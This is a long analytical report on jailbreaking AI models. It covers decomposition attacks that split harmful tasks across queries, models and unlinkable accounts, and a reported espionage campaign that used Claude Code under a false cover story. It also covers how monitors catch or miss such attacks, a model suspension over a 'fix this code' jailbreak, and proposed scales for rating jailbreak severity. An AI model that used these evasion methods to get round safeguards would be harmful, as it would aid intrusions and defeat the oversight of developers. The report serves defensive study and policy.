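| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting requests had its largest advantage on GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. This is a problem for developers who prioritise universal jailbreaks, because attackers have more reason to split their requests as jailbreaks get harder to find.

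The rise from 1% to 51% overstates what the attacker gained. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so guessing would have scored better than 1%. GPT-5 also answered only about 48% of the pieces, so many of them evidently did not look harmless enough. When a model did not refuse the original question, splitting it made the answers less accurate, a loss similar to the jailbreak tax.

A success rate of about half would also be poor for a long project. If someone needed five such answers and couldn't recognise the wrong ones, the chance of getting all five right would be about 3%, assuming the errors were independent.

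### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard part to a well-guarded model and the harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refused. One test required a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks. Alone, Llama succeeded on at most about 3% and Claude on none.

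Splitting the task within a single model hardly helped. It raised Llama's success rate from 2% to 3% and lowered that of Mistral 7B, another weak model, from 24% to 17%. The gain came from combining models with different strengths. The 43% result was also the largest improvement from any pairing. Mistral 7B, which could already do the task 24% of the time alone, reached 50% with Claude. GPT-4 judged the programs, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

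Claude did not have to produce anything harmful in these tests, so improving its refusals would not have prevented the result. A developer that tests only its own model could therefore miss the danger, and Jones and colleagues recommend that red teams also test combinations of models.

### Collecting narrow jailbreaks

An attacker who collects narrow jailbreaks has to get past the safeguards again for each forbidden piece of information. The work of finding the jailbreaks adds up, as it does in per-query jailbreaking, and each failed attempt may draw attention to the account. But once the attacker has enough narrow jailbreaks to cover a field, the collection is as useful as a universal jailbreak until the developer blocks some of them.

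Anthropic's first bounty provides a little evidence about how easily such a collection grows. Pooling each participant's own reports raised the best result by only one answer. But Anthropic did not pool reports from different people, and attackers who trade jailbreaks could have a much larger collection.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators presented the work to Claude as small,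 legitimate technical tasks and claimed to be security professionals doing defensive testing.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

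The campaign shows that attackers can cause real harm by splitting up a task before a developer stops them. But the operators also relied on a cover story, so the campaign isn't a pure example of decomposition. If the same story got Claude to help with most of the tasks, the story was close to a universal jailbreak for that kind of work. Anthropic's report doesn't include how often Claude refused.

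The operators were also not novices. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results. They used Claude for 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations a second during the busiest periods. That speed made the campaign efficient but easier to notice, so a slower attacker might have operated for longer before being caught.

The approach has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now uses a similar operating model, and that public software reproduces much of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates, who ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber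 misuse and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in their ability to coordinate many AI tasks (orchestration) rather than in technical skill.

### Who can plan the split

Someone who doesn't know how to complete a project presumably doesn't know which pieces to ask for either. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several conversations, assumes in its definition of the attack that an expert divides the task. If dividing the task always required an expert, the method would mostly help people who already had the knowledge, and blocking universal jailbreaks would still protect against novices.

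But a weak AI model can do some of the planning. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on difficult hacking exercises. The model solved none of them with a standard setup, but solved 37% to 40% when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2 that each saw only part of the task. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as attacks split within one conversation.

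These exercises are easier to plan than most real projects because each contains a hidden string of text that proves the task is complete, so the software can keep trying until it finds it. Multiple-choice questions similarly help the attacker by listing the correct answer among the options. A novice whose laboratory experiment fails has no such check, and may not know which piece was wrong or whether one was missing.

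Some attackers may spread a harmful request across several narrow ones without planning to. Before a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT about related subjects, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He reportedly did not ask directly how to build a bomb. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to block a question about fireworks law.

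### Why cyberattacks divide more easily than laboratory work

A task divides cleanly if each piece has a clear purpose of its own, many honest people ask for the same pieces, and the attacker can check each result before using it. Much cyber work meets these conditions. Administrators and intruders both need to map networks and test passwords. Programmers routinely build software from parts that different people write and test separately, and running a faulty part usually does little harm.

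Laboratory work is harder to divide because the outcome of each step depends on how well someone did the earlier ones. A person asking for help with a failed experiment has to describe what they did, and often what they are trying to make. Without these details the advice may be too general to use, but including them gives a classifier more to recognise. Decomposition is therefore a stronger objection for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where the argument for prioritising universal jailbreaks began.

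The 2025 benchmark seems to show the opposite, because splitting produced smaller gains on its cyber questions than on its biology questions. But models refused fewer of the cyber questions to begin with, so there were fewer refusals to get around. The biology questions also tested knowledge, not whether someone could make an experiment work.

It is unclear how many dangerous tasks divide cleanly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests AI agents on 253 harmful tasks that were designed to be divisible and split into six pieces on average. It can show how agents handle divisible tasks, but not how common those tasks are.

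### Monitors that read whole conversations and accounts

A monitor is more likely to recognise a task split across several requests if it reads them together. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks that develop over several messages, finds that how attackers organise their requests determines how much a monitor has to see. One conversation can be enough, but sometimes the attacker's aim is visible only across several.

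Brown and colleagues measured the benefit in their 2025 benchmark. They scored detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. An off-the-shelf filter that read single prompts scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

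They then built a monitor that kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each account and judged them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker could ask harmless questions until the earlier suspicious prompts were no longer among the most recent. Enough harmless questions still caused many more false positives.

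An attacker can also spread the pieces across several accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues developed in 2026 gives each request a suspicion score, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and has a language model review any group that accumulates enough evidence. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
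|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads each conversation separately | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Reads each conversation separately | 55% | About 1.5% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 66% | About 1.5% |

Comparing accounts helped in both tests, but the monitor caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic. A popular service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. False positives would also be a serious problem. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in about 15,000 of them.

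Six red-teamers who could see how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions for two months. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack in different sessions and accounts. This gives some support to the developers' priority on universal jailbreaks, since the reuse that makes them more dangerous also gives the developer more chances to notice them.

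### Accounts that the developer cannot link

If three accounts each ask for a different piece of a program, they may belong to three programmers or to one attacker, and the developer may see the same requests either way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor can do in this situation, using 91 harmful tasks that computers could check and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality.

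Sun and colleagues tested eight practical defences, plus one with perfect information about what each request provided. Each was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, and none stopped the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

One of the eight was *TwinGate* (2026), a system designed for traffic that nobody can trace to particular users. It outperformed three other defences in its developers' tests but blocked nothing under the limits that Sun and colleagues set.

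A hypothetical defence that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any harmless request. The text of the requests doesn't reveal that information, so better classifiers can't solve this problem by themselves.

These results are for a difficult case. Sun and colleagues included only tasks that a weak model could split into acceptable requests, and they let attackers use new accounts that the developer couldn't link. They calculate that if honest users have stable, recognisable accounts and attackers get one try, an ideal defence could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. It would have to block 17.5% if honest users had new, unlinked accounts too. Retries remove most of the advantage of stable accounts. Attackers still succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

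A well-funded group can obtain many accounts even when each one takes effort to open. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or fewer than six requests per account per day. The alleged aim was to copy Claude's abilities, but the same tactic could hide a harmful task split across accounts. Identity checks also don't stop someone who uses another customer's credentials. In a separate case, Anthropic reports that an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

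Tests can make groups of colluding accounts look easier to find than they are if colluders make up an unrealistically large share of the accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which studies copying a model through many accounts, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%.

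Linking accounts also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep conversations and compare those of strangers. Stronger identity checks would exclude some people who want to ask about an illness or a political topic anonymously. Developers could limit the loss of privacy by requiring proof of identity only for the most sensitive kinds of help, but an attacker who splits a task into ordinary-looking requests might never need that help.

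### Sharing signals between companies

Someone who divides a project between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. It shares intelligence about some campaigns with authorities and industry partners, and publishes case studies partly to help other developers recognise similar activity.

Sharing information between companies works best after one of them has noticed something wrong. That company can then describe the method or pass on technical details that identify the attacker. If an attacker splits a project across companies and each sees only harmless pieces, none has a reason to warn the others. Finding the project would require companies to compare customers' identities or conversations before they suspected anyone. That would be far more intrusive than sharing information about known attackers,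 and it would still miss requests to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

### Moving to a weaker model

Attackers can also avoid the best-defended models by using one that is easier to jailbreak or by removing the safety training from an open-weight model. How much this weakens a developer's safeguards depends on how much less capable the alternative is. Brown and colleagues noted in their 2025 benchmark paper that open-weight models had historically trailed the best closed ones by at least six months, though the gap was narrowing. Strong safeguards on a leading model therefore mostly delay misuse.

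Attackers may also need the strong model only temporarily. The Next Web describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

Switching between companies' models mostly undermines one company's claim to have made the public safer. It doesn't give that company a reason to fix narrow jailbreaks before universal ones, because a universal jailbreak still exposes more of the capabilities that only its model has. But if competitors leave equally capable models unprotected, the company's customers put up with false positives for little public benefit. This is an argument for industry-wide minimum standards.

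Combining models challenges the case for prioritising universal jailbreaks more directly, because the attacker keeps using the guarded model but asks it only for permitted help. Blocking universal jailbreaks forces the attacker to do the openly harmful parts with a weaker model, which is an obstacle only if those parts are hard. This obstacle will probably shrink as open-weight models improve. In tests by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 4% of the programming tasks when paired with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and on 43% when paired with the 70-billion-parameter version.

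## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Until then, the debate over how much narrow jailbreaks matter had mostly been among researchers and developers. The episode prompted two proposals for rating jailbreaks on a common scale, both of which treat breadth as only one of four factors.

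### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small number of organisations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

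Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, says researchers at several other companies had reportedly done the same. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

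Accounts differ on what happened just before the directive. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if officials had first raised the jailbreak in conversation.

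### What the jailbreak unlocked

Techzine reports that the exact prompt was "fix this code", which presented an attack exercise as a repair job. Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the user also learns where the software is weak. In the Amazon tests, Fable 5 identified several flaws this way, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

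Anthropic's defence depends on a comparison with other models. It says that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake. But three of the models it names belong to other companies, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the result.

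There is less public evidence for the government's view. CNAS recounts that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". The partner's credibility is a reason to believe that the jailbreak worked, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The government still had a plausible case for alarm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, which other models could also find. They don't show what the same request would reveal in code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If "fix this code" had worked equally well on such code, the jailbreak would have been much more serious than Amazon's results suggested.

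The exploit demonstration also fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The company's first statement mentioned only finding known, minor flaws. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code, and exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk activities to block. By that list, at least one answer was beyond the safety margin. The answer was probably harmless, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, but the safeguards still failed to stop something they were meant to block.

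Outside opinion was divided. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor and called the US response outsized, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk fields, citing the Fable 5 case as their example. The case is evidence that a narrow jailbreak can have large political consequences, but it is weaker evidence that this one could have caused much harm.

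Other evidence about Fable 5's safeguards is mixed. CNAS cites Anthropic's model card, which says that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks that use tools within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. FAR.AI also found none in its narrower test for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

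Anthropic also argued that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is a good argument against recalling a model over every jailbreak, but a weaker one against a rule that applies only when a jailbreak unlocks something no other available model can do. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

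### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier against Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports their view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department acted.

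Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It said a team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, the company promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

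Keeping that last promise requires a way to decide which jailbreaks are most severe. Anthropic argued that, without an agreed standard, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modelled on CVSS. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

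- Capability gain is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
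- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have the recipe.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

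The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill in prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate could still produce something that would impress a professional hacker.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the four scores are simply added:

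provisional score = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

The total corresponds to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the risk, because the scores then act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. A zero for breadth then leaves the risk implied by the other scores unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. Capability gain needs its own rule, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds no risk, however widely it works.

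A sum can also give two very different jailbreaks the same score. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first gives an attacker expert-level help with one task, by a method that is hard to find and use. The second gives slight help with several tasks and is somewhat easier to find and use.

Anthropic deals with this by letting reviewers raise the resulting level if they think the sum understates the danger. They can't lower the level. The draft gives three example reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks to create a much greater risk.

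The first of these grounds explicitly applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, so a single answer can be enough to give a narrow jailbreak a high severity rating.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

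### The same flaw in 2021 and now

Anthropic uses three imaginary cases to show how the rating depends on timing. In each, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Two of the cases take place that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell yet. The capability gain is large, because an attacker would learn of a way into a huge number of systems. Under the draft's rules, a technique that finds only this flaw would get no points for breadth, so its score would have to come from the other three axes. A reviewer could then raise the level, because Log4Shell was the kind of hard-to-find critical flaw that the draft gives as a reason for doing so.

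In the third case, set in the present, the model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic points out that the model did the same thing in each case and only the baseline changed.

The rule would also have given a clear answer in the Amazon case if everyone had accepted Anthropic's tests. If weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, even though the prompt was only a few words long and anyone could reuse it. Someone who thought the prompt would also uncover flaws that are harder to find would give it a higher score. The scale makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but they would still need to test the prompt on harder code to find out who was right.

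### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members include Anthropic and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four scores, each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating between low and critical.

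A jailbreak gets zero for scope if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. It gets three, the top score, if it works without a redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. That bar is fairly low, because a jailbreak could meet it and still fail on most of the requests in a test like FAR.AI's.

For ease of deployment, a score of zero means a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and a three means a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. For ease of discovery, a zero means finding the technique requires privileged access, specialised infrastructure or a lot of money, and a three means anyone can look it up.

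Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. This presumably means that a jailbreak with a very large gain can't be rated low just because it is narrow and hard to find, and one with little gain can't be rated high just because it is broad and public. If so, of the two jailbreaks that tied under Anthropic's sum, the one that gives expert-level help would rank higher without anyone having to use discretion.

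| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What breadth means | Number of targets, tasks or attack types | Whether the jailbreak works across unrelated kinds of attack |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Attacks about as capable as an unguarded model's |
| How the scores combine | The sum is a floor, and reviewers may raise the level | Severity plus likelihood, with capability gain as floor and ceiling |
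| Final levels | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

For the top capability gain score, Anthropic compares the output with what experts can do, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. But zero still means no improvement on existing tools in the Forum's version, so a jailbreak that completely removes a mediocre model's safeguards would seem to fit both zero and three. Zero is more sensible, since the attacker could do as well with another tool.

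Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it fails. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that gets a model to carry one out rates zero for capability gain unless the result is better than what they could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful. The rating means that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

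Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar and suggested that Anthropic may have helped write the second, though it had no confirmation. No government appears to have adopted either scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

### How much breadth should count

Some earlier scales gave breadth far more weight. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI systems, uses this formula:

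score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of companies, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, so breadth makes up 70% of the score. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers are of 80% quality.

Under this formula, a jailbreak that gets one perfect answer from one of the ten models scores about 3.7, even if the answer is an unknown flaw in software that much of the internet relies on. A jailbreak that works everywhere but gives answers of 50% quality scores 8.5. The formula is a reasonable way to identify techniques that many companies need to defend against, but a poor way to identify emergencies, because it ignores whether the answers are dangerous or new.

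The two industry scales avoid this problem by putting capability gain first. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly thinks people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

A universal jailbreak of a very capable model would still rate near the top of either scale, because it unlocks the model's most dangerous abilities along with everything else. Developers therefore still have good reason to prevent universal jailbreaks. The scales do change how narrow jailbreaks are treated, since a narrow jailbreak scores lower for its narrowness but a developer can't dismiss it without looking at what it produced.

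Breadth also affects risk in two ways. Anthropic notes that a broader technique lets an attacker hit more targets and is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. The original argument about novices and long tasks concerns the second effect. A single breadth score combines the two, so it doesn't show whether a jailbreak helps an attacker find one type of flaw in thousands of programs or helps with every stage of a single break-in.

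The draft also puts more weight on experts than the original argument did. It gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or speed up experts, and a lower score to help that only novices would find useful. This suits cyberattacks, where a few skilled people with better tools can do enormous damage. But a jailbreak that turned a hundred thousand novices into mediocre hackers might also do a lot of harm, and most of its score would have to come from being broad, easy and public.

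CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion correspond roughly to capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth matters because a jailbreak that survives a whole automated attack is much more useful to an intruder than one that gets a single reply. The industry scales cover depth only indirectly, through the effort an attack requires.

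### Weaknesses of the scales

The moving baseline is the most debatable part of both industry scales. It makes sense when a developer is deciding what to fix today, since there is little point in urgently blocking something any scanner can do. But it also means a jailbreak's severity rating can fall because rival models have improved, even if no one has fixed the jailbreak.

Suppose five companies release equally capable models and an attacker can jailbreak all of them. Each company can say that its jailbreak adds nothing, because the attacker could use one of the other four models. All five jailbreaks then rate zero, even though the five models together have made a dangerous ability available to everyone. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other tools do without a jailbreak. Anthropic used that stricter comparison in June, when it said that other models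 found the flaws without any bypass. But a single developer that releases a model without effective safeguards could still lower the ratings of jailbreaks in everyone else's models.

A rating also depends on who assigns it. Anthropic published its draft just after a dispute in which a low severity rating would have helped the company. Techzine objected to letting Anthropic write the basis for rules that might bind its competitors, and noted that OpenAI was not on the list of partners. The Forum's version has wider support, since OpenAI is a member. But the Forum's members are AI developers, who would be rating flaws in their own products.

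The rule that reviewers can't lower the level gives only partial protection, because the same reviewers decide the four scores that determine it. The discoverability score is especially easy to influence. It can be zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so the kind of non-disclosure agreement most bounties require can reduce the official severity of a jailbreak that still works. The danger is lower while the technique stays secret, but somebody else may find it independently.

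CNAS would have the government rate severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. This would address some of the problems of self-assessment, and officials could check directly whether weaker models produce the same result. In June, the government imposed its controls while the severity was still in dispute. A standing process would have given officials test results to consider before they acted, though it wouldn't have guaranteed a mild response.

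Techzine also doubts that Chinese developers would adopt an American standard, and thinks that only very intrusive restrictions on open models could make one work. That is a serious obstacle to controlling what attackers can get, but less of a problem for helping a developer and its government agree on what to fix first, since they can do that without anyone else.

Both industry scales apply only to cyberattacks, but the case for blocking universal jailbreaks began with biological and chemical weapons. Extending the scales to those weapons would be difficult. Anthropic took less than three weeks to compare Fable 5 with weaker models by giving them the same code and seeing whether they found the same flaws. Measuring capability gain in biology would require showing that a jailbroken model helps people do laboratory work they couldn't do with other tools. The 2025 trial with novices took months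 and still left a wide range of possible answers. A reviewer scoring a new biological jailbreak would have to rely mostly on expert judgement for capability gain, the score that matters most.
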